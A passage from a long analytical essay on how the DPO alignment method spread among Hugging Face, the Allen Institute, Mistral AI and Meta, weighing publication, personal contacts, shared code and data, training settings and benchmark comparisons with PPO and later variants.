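The Stanford researchers' advice to Hugging Face could have been anything from comments on a draft to help with a training run that kept failing. If they supplied something that the team needed and could not have found in the paper, the most influential early use of DPO is poor evidence that a paper is enough to spread a training method. If they only confirmed what the team had already worked out, their advice hardly affects that argument.

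The authors also explained DPO in public, where any developer could benefit. When practitioners were alarmed to see the rewards implied by their model fall during training, Interconnects referred them to the code-sharing site GitHub, where one author had explained why this was normal.

Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* records a larger debate that followed in late 2023. On 24 November, Mitchell answered the concerns behind IPO with a one-page note on how to modify DPO. Three days later, Rafailov posted a long thread on how to think about the method and which experiments were still needed. On 1 December, Sharma published a comparison of DPO, IPO and another variant on Anthropic's dialogue data and found all three fairly similar. The next day, Mitchell added results in which answers became shorter during training, the opposite of what most people expected.

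These exchanges came after Zephyr and Tülu 2, so they can't have helped with either. Mixtral came out nine days after the last exchange, so a large influence on it is also unlikely. Meta had more time to use the exchanges, since it released its first DPO-trained models the following April.

The authors also wrote papers about much of what they learned later. Finn's CV lists work from 2024 on DPO's tendency to produce long answers and on over-optimization in direct alignment algorithms. A developer who had never met the group could so follow a good part of its thinking.

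Private conversation was also common in the field. Lambert thanked all three lead authors for taking part in the debate, and he cited "many conversations" as his reason for believing that the leading labs trained their reward models separately. At least some researchers outside the labs were evidently learning things the labs had not published.

### Whether advice counts as an effect of publication

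Defenders of the publication explanation can reply that Hugging Face asked about DPO only because the paper existed. If the Stanford group had kept the method to itself or told only a few contacts, the Zephyr team would probably not have known to ask. On this view, the advice resulted from publication and shouldn't count against the explanation.

The reply is right about where the advice came from, but accepting it means dropping the claim that publication was enough by itself. As an invented example, suppose a team with only the paper had a 50% chance of producing a good DPO model within five months, and advice from the authors raised that to 80%. Without the paper, the chance would be nearly zero even with the advice, so the paper would matter more, but the advice would still account for 30 of the 80 percentage points.

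Whether the advice should count as part of publication also depends on who could get it. An explanation on GitHub is much like an appendix to the paper, because anyone can read it for free. Advice to one team is less like publication, because other teams might not have been able to get the same help. Hugging Face ran the site where most open developers shared their models, so the Stanford researchers had good reason to answer its questions, but they might not have replied to an unknown team.

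DPO's university origin may have helped its adoption, partly by making conversation easier. As doctoral students, the authors could discuss their method freely with a company that wanted to use it. Researchers at OpenAI or Google would usually have to be more cautious about helping another developer.

Zephyr therefore fits both the publication route and the people route. It also fits Azoulay and colleagues' suggestion, from their study of scientists who move, that many firms absorb academic research by talking to the researchers. In the illustrative calculation of how DPO spread, the advice is a reason to prefer the higher of the two results for the people explanation, 0.20. It doesn't justify a much higher figure, because a line of thanks is much weaker evidence than an author joining the team.

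### People who moved between adopters

The Allen Institute learned about DPO partly from someone who had already used it. Nathan Lambert co-wrote the Zephyr paper at Hugging Face and, a month later, the Tülu 2 paper at the Allen Institute. His biography from his publisher, Simon & Schuster (*Nathan Lambert*), confirms that he worked for Hugging Face before becoming the institute's post-training lead.

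This fits the people route, although Lambert had not invented DPO. He could bring what Hugging Face had learned from the paper, from its own experiments and perhaps from the authors' advice. The settings that Tülu 2 copied from Zephyr were public, so a team without him could have copied them too. He may have helped more by persuading colleagues to trust an unusually low learning rate on an expensive run, or by warning them about approaches that had failed. How much difference that made is unknown.

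His move also means that Zephyr and Tülu 2 are not independent tests. If the Stanford authors' advice was essential to Zephyr, Tülu 2 benefited from it indirectly. Counting the models as two separate successes from the paper alone would overstate the evidence that publication spreads training methods.

Teven Le Scao is a possible link between Hugging Face and Mistral AI. Tunstall and colleagues thank him for helping with Zephyr's initial experiments, and their references list him as an author of Mistral 7B, the base model they used. He had worked with members of the Zephyr team before, as Thomas Wolf and Alexander Rush were among his many co-authors on a 2021 paper that Tunstall and colleagues also cite.

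The evidence doesn't show that Le Scao brought DPO to Mistral AI, although the company released its DPO-trained Mixtral model less than two months after Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues don't specify whether the initial experiments involved DPO, and he may have helped them with the Mistral model instead. Mistral AI's announcement of Mixtral doesn't connect him with its choice of training method. The company could have taken DPO from the Stanford paper, from Zephyr's published recipe or from some other contact. Determining which would require a dated account from someone who trained Mixtral.

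Meta has the fewest recorded personal ties to DPO. No DPO author is known to have worked there before Llama 3, IRIS Lab lists no former member there, and there is no acknowledged advice, as there is for Hugging Face. Lambert's biography mentions earlier work at Facebook AI, but it gives no dates and doesn't link him to Meta's use of DPO. A company with so many researchers probably had employees who knew someone in the Stanford group, and such contacts would leave little trace. Even so, Meta is the most likely of the four developers to have learned the method from published work.

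## What the code, data and training settings contributed

The DPO paper came out at the end of May 2023, but nobody trained a widely noticed model with the method until October. If the paper had contained everything a developer needed, such a model should have come sooner. The five-month gap therefore raises the question of whether developers adopted DPO mainly because of the paper or because of tools and data that other people made.

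### What developers were waiting for

The Zephyr team could not have built its model in the summer. In their reference list, Tunstall and colleagues date the papers on their base model, Mistral 7B, and their preference data, UltraFeedback, to October 2023, the month they released Zephyr. Models and datasets sometimes go online before their papers, so the team may have had them a few weeks earlier, but most of the five months had probably passed by then.

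Developers did have other materials, including Anthropic's public dialogue data, which the Stanford group had trained on, and Llama 2, which Meta released in July. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that people had spent months trying to carry recipes over from PPO to DPO, which he thought probably worked best with quite different tasks, datasets and scales. So developers were waiting for better data and a better base model, and they were also taking their settings from PPO recipes that probably didn't suit DPO.

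### The code that DPO adds

The loss itself can't explain the delay. In simplified Python, with `logp` standing for a function that adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, SFT and DPO compare as follows:

```python
# SFT: one answer per prompt
loss = -logp(model, prompt, answer).mean()

# DPO: two answers per prompt, plus a frozen reference model
gap     = logp(model, prompt, chosen) - logp(model, prompt, rejected)
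ref_gap = logp(reference, prompt, chosen) - logp(reference, prompt, rejected)
loss    = -logsigmoid(beta * (gap - ref_gap)).mean()
```

The remaining steps, computing the gradient and updating the model, are the same in both cases. According to Interconnects, the addition is four to six lines of code, plus some changes to what the script logs.

Besides these lines, a usable program has to load preference pairs, run the reference model as well as the one being trained, and place everything on the right chips. This is routine for a team that trains language models but an obstacle for a student or a small company.

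The Stanford group did much of that work in its reference code, which Eric Mitchell hosted on GitHub. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the code runs both SFT and DPO and supports any text-generating model in Hugging Face's standard format. Users can add their own models and datasets. In late 2023, the repository gained support for IPO, Google DeepMind's variant.

Zephyr's developers instead used TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), Hugging Face's open library for post-training, which already had programs for SFT, reward models and PPO. TRL's *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer* release notes announce a DPO program by Kashif Rasul, available to "anyone that wants to use it". The notes are undated, but the library's DPO code must have existed by October 2023, because Hugging Face used it for Zephyr.

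The release notes also list small repairs to the new trainer. Contributors made sure that all the data in a batch sat on the same device, removed an unnecessary setting and fixed the logging. None of this required any insight into DPO, and without a shared library each team would have had to do it alone. (The notes even get the method's name wrong, calling it "Direct Policy Optimization".)

For Zephyr, though, TRL was hardly an outside cause, because much the same group wrote the tool and trained the model. Rasul is an author of the Zephyr paper, and so are six of the seven people whom Tunstall and colleagues credit as TRL's authors. Without TRL, they could have used the Stanford code or written their own.

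The library probably mattered more to later developers. Hugging Face's current documentation, *DPO Trainer*, gives a complete example in about six lines, which load a model and a version of the UltraFeedback dataset and start the training. If the user doesn't supply a reference model, the program uses the starting model. A developer can now train with DPO without having read the Stanford paper.

The trainer also offers 15 choices of loss, one of which uses the hinge from Google's earlier SLiC work. A developer can try that loss by changing one word in the settings. In 2023, the developer would have had to write the code for it, and might have chosen DPO simply because code for DPO already existed. RRHF, whose developers released code a month before the DPO paper, is not among the 15. Its absence could be a cause or a result of how few people use it.

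### UltraFeedback

A developer with working code still needed preference pairs covering the wide range of requests people make of a chat assistant. Interconnects estimated that a preference dataset general enough for PPO would cost millions of dollars, which was more than most open developers could afford.

UltraFeedback avoided this cost by using GPT-4's ratings. Ganqu Cui and colleagues collected roughly 256,000 answers, four to a prompt, from a range of models including Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 scored them on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and whether they followed the instructions. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent preference dataset of this kind.

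Nothing in that design was specific to DPO. The scores could have been used to train a reward model for PPO, and RRHF could have used all four ranked answers. DPO uses two answers at a time, so the Zephyr team discarded half of the answers in the collection.

Lambert nonetheless suspected in Interconnects that something about UltraFeedback helped DPO, though he didn't know what. One possibility he raised in a later post is that GPT-4's choices are more consistent than people's. He put its accuracy at about 80% on general chat and reasoning, against 70% for human annotators. DPO might benefit from cleaner labels because it learns directly from each pair, without a reward model to smooth out the errors. That explanation is plausible but untested in these models.

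Part of the apparent breakthrough may also have come from training data that matched the tests. GPT-4 served as both rater and judge, which Interconnects describes as a possible form of contamination that is hard to measure. A clearer case involved TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some of its questions were among UltraFeedback's prompts, so Zephyr and Tülu 2 had trained on material from the test, and both scored very well on it.

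Because the dataset was public, other people could find and fix this fault. The Allen Institute released a version without the TruthfulQA questions. Argilla, which makes tools for training data, corrected the dataset and repeated Zephyr's DPO stage on it to make a model named Notus.

UltraFeedback gave developers who could not afford their own annotators a way to build a general chat model with DPO. The method did not technically require the dataset. The Stanford group had reported good results on other data, and Meta later trained Llama 3 on comparisons from its own annotators.

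### The learning rate was in the appendix

In his textbook, Lambert singles out one setting as a cause of the delay: the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's parameters. DPO needed what he calls "surprisingly low learning rates". The table compares the rate in Zephyr and Tülu 2 with others a developer might have used.

| Training run or default | Learning rate | Multiple of Zephyr's DPO rate |
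|---|---|---|
| DPO stage of Zephyr and Tülu 2 | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| Default in the DPO paper | 0.000001 | 2 |
| Nvidia's DPO test on its HelpSteer data | 0.000009 | 18 |
| SFT stage of Zephyr | 0.00002 | 40 |
| General default in Hugging Face's training tools | 0.00005 | 100 |
| Usual default, according to Interconnects | 0.0003 | 600 |

A likely reason for DPO's sensitivity is that its loss falls as the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers widens, however the model widens it. Large training steps can do this quickly by making the rejected answer very improbable, but they can also damage the model's other abilities. SFT is less sensitive because it always trains the model to make a particular text more probable.

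But the low learning rate had been published before the autumn. Rafailov and colleagues gave 0.000001 as their default in the first version of the paper, in the same appendix as the code for the loss. Zephyr used half that rate and half the batch size, 32 pairs instead of 64. Developers often change the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and by that rule of thumb the two settings are equivalent.

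The abstract of the DPO paper says that the method removes the need for significant tuning of settings. That may have been roughly true for anyone who used the settings in the appendix, but many people evidently didn't. Nvidia's researchers used nine times the learning rate given there when they compared DPO with PPO on their own preference dataset, HelpSteer, and PPO came out slightly ahead. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considered the result inconclusive, partly because of the high rate. A company that ran a similar test in private could easily have concluded that DPO was weaker and dropped it.

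Readers had some grounds for not treating the appendix as a recipe. It lists the learning rate as one default among several, with no warning that a higher one might fail. It also wasn't fully reliable, since the first version gives the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) as Adam and a later one gives it as RMSprop. The learning rate was right, but readers had little reason to trust it over their own habits until a well-known model was trained with a similar one.

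Zephyr's developers also learned things that were not in the Stanford paper. After one pass over UltraFeedback, their model ranked almost every training pair correctly. Developers usually take this as a sign of overfitting, where a model memorizes its examples, and stop training. Tunstall and colleagues trained for three passes and got their best scores. They also found that longer DPO training made the model worse if it had been through more than one pass of SFT. A well-equipped team could have learned the same things by trial and error, but other teams didn't need to because Zephyr's developers published their findings along with their code, data and full settings.

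Hugging Face has since built some of this knowledge into TRL. According to the documentation, the DPO trainer's default learning rate is 0.000001, instead of the general default of 0.00005, and its default $\beta$ is 0.1. The trainer's two defaults match the values in the Stanford appendix. A user who doesn't change the settings now gets the low rate without needing to know that the learning rate had been a problem.

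### Tülu 2 as a partial test of code against know-how

Tülu 2 helps to separate these contributions, because its developers changed some of Zephyr's ingredients and kept others.

| Ingredient | Zephyr-7B | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO code | TRL | A separate implementation in JAX, Google's numerical library |
| Base model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters |
| SFT data | Conversations generated by GPT-3.5 | A mixture of human and generated examples |
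| Preference data | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback |
| DPO learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |

The 70-billion-parameter model worked on its first run, with settings copied from a model a tenth of its size. TRL's code and Mistral's base model were therefore not essential. The Allen Institute had a practical reason not to use TRL, which, according to Interconnects, did not support much of the institute's hardware. A team that skilled could add the loss to its own system without much trouble, as the few lines above suggest.

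The know-how transferred much better than the code. The institute's researchers even copied choices they couldn't fully justify, such as making three passes over the data. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval score rose by about 5 points in the first pass and 4 in the second, and barely changed in the third. Lambert says in Interconnects that the team released the three-pass version "for mostly vibes reasons".

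Both models used UltraFeedback and the same low learning rate, so comparing them can't show whether the data or the learning rate mattered more. Lambert also worked on both, so some of the know-how may have come from him rather than from the published settings. The comparison suggests that the settings and data together were enough for a capable team, whichever code it used.

The starting model also mattered, and a developer with the right loss could still see little benefit. DPO did not improve the smallest Tülu 2 model's MT-Bench score, although the larger models used the same recipe. The developers of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from late 2023, also saw no significant gain from a preliminary DPO trial on their starting model, OpenChat 3.5, as quoted in Interconnects. They suspected this was because OpenChat had already been through another kind of training on fixed preference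 data, and they chose a reinforcement learning method instead.

### Lambert's view that chance played a part

By December 2023, Lambert had concluded that Zephyr and Tülu 2 succeeded because of their data and the search for good settings, not because of changes to the training algorithm. He wrote in Interconnects that data, tools and ways of testing models limited open developers more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning did. He added that it seemed "up to chance" that the breakthrough models had used DPO, though he gave some credit to UltraFeedback and to DPO's simplicity.

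He was well placed to judge because he had worked on both models. He also had no obvious interest in playing down DPO, which had just given his team its best result. He has kept this opinion, writing in his textbook that the choice among direct alignment algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data.

If he is right, DPO has a large following partly because it was the method in use when good data arrived, and a small change could have led to a different outcome. If Hugging Face had trained on UltraFeedback with SLiC-HF or RRHF and produced an equally good model in October 2023, other developers would probably have copied that recipe. TRL's main preference trainer might have a different name, and the Stanford paper would be one of several respected papers on the subject.

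The methods didn't have equal chances, however, because a team with new data and a few hours on its chips will usually try the one that is easiest to run, and Hugging Face already had DPO in its library. The data also wouldn't have produced Zephyr without some method that learns from the contrast between answers, since more SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers lowered the scores. Chance may help to explain why developers chose DPO over its close relatives, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they adopted a method of this general type.

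### Whether tools and data count as publication

Publication, defined broadly, includes everything that anyone could download for free: the paper, the reference code, TRL, UltraFeedback, the base models and Zephyr's recipe. Each of these made the others more useful. Under this definition, DPO shows how well open research can spread a method when the published parts work together.

On a narrower reading, the Stanford group published a paper and some code, and its method became popular only when other people supplied the missing data and base model. The UltraFeedback dataset and Mistral 7B were separate projects that would presumably have appeared without DPO. If they had stayed private, people might have kept debating the paper without a well-known DPO-trained model to settle the question.

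The narrower reading fits the data and base models better than it fits the tools. Rasul could write TRL's DPO trainer because the paper was public, so the trainer is a consequence of publication, as are the settings that Hugging Face worked out and shared. UltraFeedback doesn't depend on the paper in this way, so it was a separate cause, and possibly a necessary one for Zephyr. Dividing the credit into percentages would make little sense, because if Zephyr needed both the paper and the data, removing either would have prevented it.

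Meta had its own annotators, base models and engineers, and could have tested the loss with nothing but the paper. The claim that the paper would have stayed unused without the code, data and training settings is therefore too strong. It is more believable for a small team without Meta's resources, at least for the first year or so.

The two readings have different implications for someone who plans to publish only a paper. If publication includes code and data, a paper alone is incomplete, and the researcher can complete the publication by releasing a program that runs, warning readers about settings that depart from common practice, and training a model that people want to use. The Stanford group released working code and printed the right learning rate, but it was Hugging Face that showed the rate mattered.

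If the materials are a separate cause, whether a method spreads depends more on other people. DPO needed preference pairs, which many groups were already collecting for RLHF, so its inventors could expect suitable data to become available. If a method needs a kind of data nobody else wants, its inventors would have to create the data themselves or find a developer that could afford to. Even a complete release doesn't guarantee that a method will spread, as RRHF's developers found.

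## Whether DPO spread on its merits

RRHF failed to spread even though its code was public a month before DPO, so DPO must have had some advantage besides being public. The simplest explanation is that it was a better method. Later methods help to test this because they were also published, and their results seemed to improve on DPO's.

### Four later methods

IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are among the best known. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting. If people always prefer the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, so training has no natural stopping point. IPO gives the gap a target:

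$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\ell_\theta(x,y_c)-\ell_\theta(x,y_r)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target for the gap is 5. If a pair's gap has already reached 7, DPO widens it further, while IPO brings it back to 5.

KTO trains on single answers that someone has marked as good or bad instead of on pairs of answers, so a company that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can use it directly. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh losses against gains.

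ORPO removes both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. It adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to those of the rejected one. (The odds of something with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$.)

SimPO keeps the SFT stage but also removes the reference model. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

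$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer.

| Method | First public | Origin | Best-known model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | October 2023 | Google DeepMind | None widely known |
| KTO | February 2024 | Stanford University and the start-up Contextual AI | None widely known |
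| ORPO | March 2024 | KAIST, a South Korean university | A 141-billion-parameter Zephyr model (April 2024) |
| SimPO | May 2024 | University of Virginia and Princeton University | The inventors' own version of Google's Gemma 2 |

The inventors of KTO, ORPO and SimPO released code. TRL and the Stanford group's repository both supported IPO by December 2023, according to Interconnects.

All four methods therefore had much of what DPO had at the start, including a public paper, a short loss function and working code. They came from a frontier lab, a start-up and several universities, so their origins don't explain why they spread less than DPO. None became a regular stage in training the main models of Meta, Mistral AI or the Allen Institute. ORPO came closest, at Hugging Face, but its inventors helped to build the Zephyr model that used it, so that case doesn't show how far the paper alone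 would have spread the method.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer methods. DPO competed with PPO, which was hard to run, but the newer methods competed with DPO, which was easy to run and already widely used. A team with a working DPO setup needed a good reason to change it. The four methods are evidence that publication with code doesn't guarantee use, but developers may have read the papers, tried the code and decided to stay with DPO.

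### Whether the newer methods were better

Developers would have had good reason to stay with DPO if its successors performed no better. Each method's inventors had chosen their own models and data for testing it, so the results were hard to compare. Two later studies tested several methods under the same conditions.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method and compared the best results. On the Reddit summarization task, those four methods each won between 90% and 92% of comparisons.

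In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested DPO and 19 variants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found that no variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. Li also tested fewer methods on models of different sizes.

The table gives some of the results from both studies. In Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

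| Method | Arena-Hard, 8 billion parameters (% wins) | GSM8K, 1.5 billion (% correct) | GSM8K, 7 billion (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 19.1 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | — | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | 53.9 | — |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that every method did about as well as DPO or worse. On Arena-Hard, SimPO and ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO, but the uncertainty was nearly 2 points either way. SFT alone scored 2.6, so learning from preference pairs mattered far more than which of these losses the developer used.

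SimPO came last in Li's small model and first in the larger one. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but the settings may also have contributed. Li used $\beta=0.1$ for every method, and SimPO's per-token averages are much smaller than the totals DPO uses, so the same $\beta$ may not have suited both. The figures at 7 billion parameters also come from effectively one run per method. Li's study is a preprint by a single researcher, and its rankings at any one size deserve less weight than the general finding that no variant was reliably better.

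ORPO was promoted as needing no separate SFT stage, but it did worse without one. When Gorbatovski and colleagues skipped that stage on the 8-billion-parameter model, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on a newer version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. With a separate SFT stage first, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

Li notes a precedent in research on generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of image generator. In 2018, Lucic and colleagues compared many variants under equal conditions and found that most did not improve on the original.

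These results support the claim that DPO's successors failed to replace it because they offered little that it lacked. But if several losses work about equally well, quality can't explain why developers settled on DPO rather than, say, IPO. DPO had the advantage of coming out earlier.

### The original experiments

The comparison with PPO matters more for DPO's uptake in 2023, since PPO was the method DPO might replace. The first evidence came from DPO's inventors, Rafailov and colleagues, who tested it on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

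In one task, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A separate classifier measured how positive the text was, so the team knew the true reward. Over 22 training runs, covering DPO, PPO and other methods, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given divergence from the reference model. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. DPO and PPO pursue the same objective, so in principle PPO with the true reward should have done at least as well. Its worse result suggests either that the team ran PPO poorly or that PPO is hard to run well.

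The second task was summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both with the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) set to zero. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$, so they thought DPO might do better still. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

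They also asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. People chose DPO's 58% of the time, but agreed with one another on just 65% of these judgments. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. The summaries were evidently close in quality, and a modest change in how the team measured it could reverse the result.

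For the third task, dialogue, the team tested a PPO model that other developers had trained on Anthropic's data, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, a base model without any preference training. The team therefore replaced PPO with best-of-128, in which a model generates 128 answers and a reward model picks one. This takes far too much computation for everyday use. DPO matched or beat best-of-128, but this procedure is only a rough stand-in for PPO, so the experiment provides little evidence of how DPO would compare with a well-trained PPO model.

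In 2023, a developer reading the paper had good reason to try DPO, but much less reason to expect it to beat PPO on a large chat model, or when a team with more reinforcement learning experience ran PPO.

### Later comparisons with PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, asked why PPO did so badly in academic tests when successful products such as ChatGPT relied on it. They found that much of the reason was how researchers ran PPO. (The lead author is not the Xu of Meta's Pairwise Cringe paper.)

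The table shows results for a 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's five attempts passes the tests. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above it.

| Training | Introductory problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 |
| PPO with a small batch | 18.0 |
| PPO, rescaling each batch's advantages to a standard range | 38.1 |
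| PPO, with a larger batch | 42.3 |
| PPO, with a slowly updated reference model | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 |

PPO was the best method in the comparison after three changes, none of them specific to language models. Researchers who had stopped at the small-batch version would have concluded that PPO halved the model's score.

PPO's advantage in dialogue was smaller. In GPT-4's evaluation on Anthropic's data, the PPO model won 42% of comparisons, the DPO model won 30%, and the rest were ties. In the harder CodeContests programming test, PPO solved 22.4% of problems, SFT 15.2% and ordinary DPO none.

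DPO's zero should be treated with some caution. Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code, so the run had failed outright. They worked hard to find what made PPO succeed but describe no comparable search for DPO, which is sensitive to the learning rate. Researchers tend to tune the method they are studying more carefully than the one they compare it with, so this study may underrate DPO just as the original paper underrated PPO.

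The same study is evidence that DPO was better than its early rivals. In the dialogue test, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers. It preferred the DPO model's answers 55% of the time and the chosen answers 24% of the time. For RRHF, the figures were 28% and 39%. If developers who tried both methods in 2023 saw anything like this difference, they had a good reason to use DPO.

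Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, made a more even-handed comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on the same preference data, using five datasets in turn and at most 60,908 pairs from each, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. They had released Tülu 2 with DPO the year before, so they had no obvious interest in favouring PPO.

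PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Both methods scored highest with UltraFeedback, where PPO reached 62.2 and DPO 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the model before preference training. DPO achieved about four fifths of PPO's improvement on that dataset.

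The choice of data had a much larger effect. When Ivison and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 14 datasets, the averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

In 2026, Li found a wider gap between DPO and reinforcement learning on mathematics. Li used a relative of PPO that compares several newly generated answers to the same problem and so needs no value function. It brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO. SFT, which trains the model to imitate correct solutions, also beat DPO, at 54.4%. But reinforcement learning's advantage was confined to problems like those in the training data. On a harder mathematics test, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of one another.

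These studies suggest that well-run reinforcement learning beats DPO by a small margin on general chat and a larger one on some tasks with checkable answers. Lambert, a co-author of the Allen Institute study, describes DPO and its relatives as "a hair behind". The main evidence against this is Meta's report that DPO performed better for Llama 3, but Meta published no figures for it.

### Why DPO might have a lower ceiling

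Researchers have proposed two main technical reasons for the gap. One is that DPO usually learns from answers written before training began. As the model changes, it starts to write new kinds of answers that the fixed preference pairs don't cover, so DPO can't correct them as PPO can.

Xu and colleagues tested this with a dataset about safe and harmful requests. They first applied DPO to a model previously trained on unrelated data, and 55.4% of its answers were safe. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO brought the model closer to the preference data and raised the figure to 71.8%. They then had the model write new answers, used a reward model to label them, and repeated DPO. After four rounds, 99.9% of its answers were safe, about the same as with PPO, but they were less helpful than PPO's.

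*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already reported that adding newly generated answers improved on ordinary DPO, and Meta's six rounds for Llama 3 used the same principle. New answers reduce the problem, but the developer has to generate and judge them, which loses some of DPO's simplicity.

How much staleness matters is still unsettled. Lambert says work around Tülu 3 in 2024 suggested that it helps to include the model's own answers in training. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams later did well with pairs of answers from other companies' models, apparently because one answer in each pair was much better than the other.

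The other proposed reason is that DPO can reduce the probability of the chosen answer. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible answers and only one pair in the data, in which A is preferred to B.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible result of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Result of PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss for this pair is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B. The loss is at its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so training can cut A's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 and give the rest to C, which nobody rated. PPO can't do this, because its KL penalty becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

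The original DPO theory assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability. Real language models do, but the reference model in the example doesn't, so Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such answers unlikely, because its penalty applies to whatever the model writes.

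Lambert treats the effect as a possible reason for DPO's lower maximum performance. Researchers have proposed modified loss functions to limit the effect, as Meta's extra SFT term does.

### Performance or convenience

DPO's convenience is easier to establish than its performance. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO performed better, but they still describe DPO as requiring less computation, time and engineering effort. The question is whether convenience or performance did more to get developers to use DPO.

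The early adopters' stated reasons suggest that they chose DPO for convenience. Neither the Zephyr team nor the Tülu 2 team had compared DPO with PPO on its own model. Among the developers whose use of DPO is well documented, only Meta claimed that it performed better, and Meta also said that it needed less compute.

Developers did not start to leave DPO after two research groups reported in 2024 that PPO did better, which suggests that performance was not DPO's main attraction. In its July 2024 account, Meta describes dropping PPO. The Allen Institute used DPO again in Tülu 3 that November, after its own researchers had found PPO ahead. Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or a similar method.

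Their choice makes sense if a cheaper method leaves more time and money for improving the data. By a rough calculation from the Allen Institute's results, a team that picked one of the 14 datasets at random and trained with DPO would score 57.3 on average. If it tried two datasets and kept the better model, it would average 58.5. Switching to PPO on a single dataset would add 0.7, for an average of about 58.0. For such a team, a second DPO run would therefore help more than a change of algorithm. A team that knew the datasets well would start with a good one and gain less from a second run, but it would still benefit from testing changes quickly.

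Developers did take on the extra work of reinforcement learning when it offered more, as it did from 2025 on tasks with checkable answers. This also fits the idea that DPO spread because it took little effort and worked well enough, even if it wasn't the best method. An easy method that left chat models no better than SFT did would have had little appeal.

### What merit leaves unexplained

A developer can choose only among the methods it knows about. DPO's merits can explain why Hugging Face chose it over PPO, RRHF or SLiC-HF, but not how it became an option. If the Stanford group had kept DPO private, Hugging Face would have had to choose among the other methods, even though DPO would have needed just as little compute and worked just as well.

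DPO's merit and its publication could both help explain why it spread. But merit is equally compatible with the other two routes, staff moving between companies and independent discovery. People who change companies are more likely to bring a technique that works, and independent groups are more likely to look for one that solves a pressing problem. Showing that DPO was good therefore does little to establish how it spread. If anything, its usefulness makes independent discovery slightly more plausible, because more people had a reason to look for something like it.

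The quality studies found PPO at least as good as DPO, which suggests that a company already able to run PPO would have lost little in quality without the DPO paper.

DPO's ease of use also made publication more effective, because a reader who doubted the paper could test the method in a few days with an existing SFT program. To test a published improvement to PPO, a reader first needed a working PPO system, and a failed attempt would not have shown whether the idea or the system was at fault. Without an expert's help, readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a complicated method has merit.

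### The problem of choosing a success

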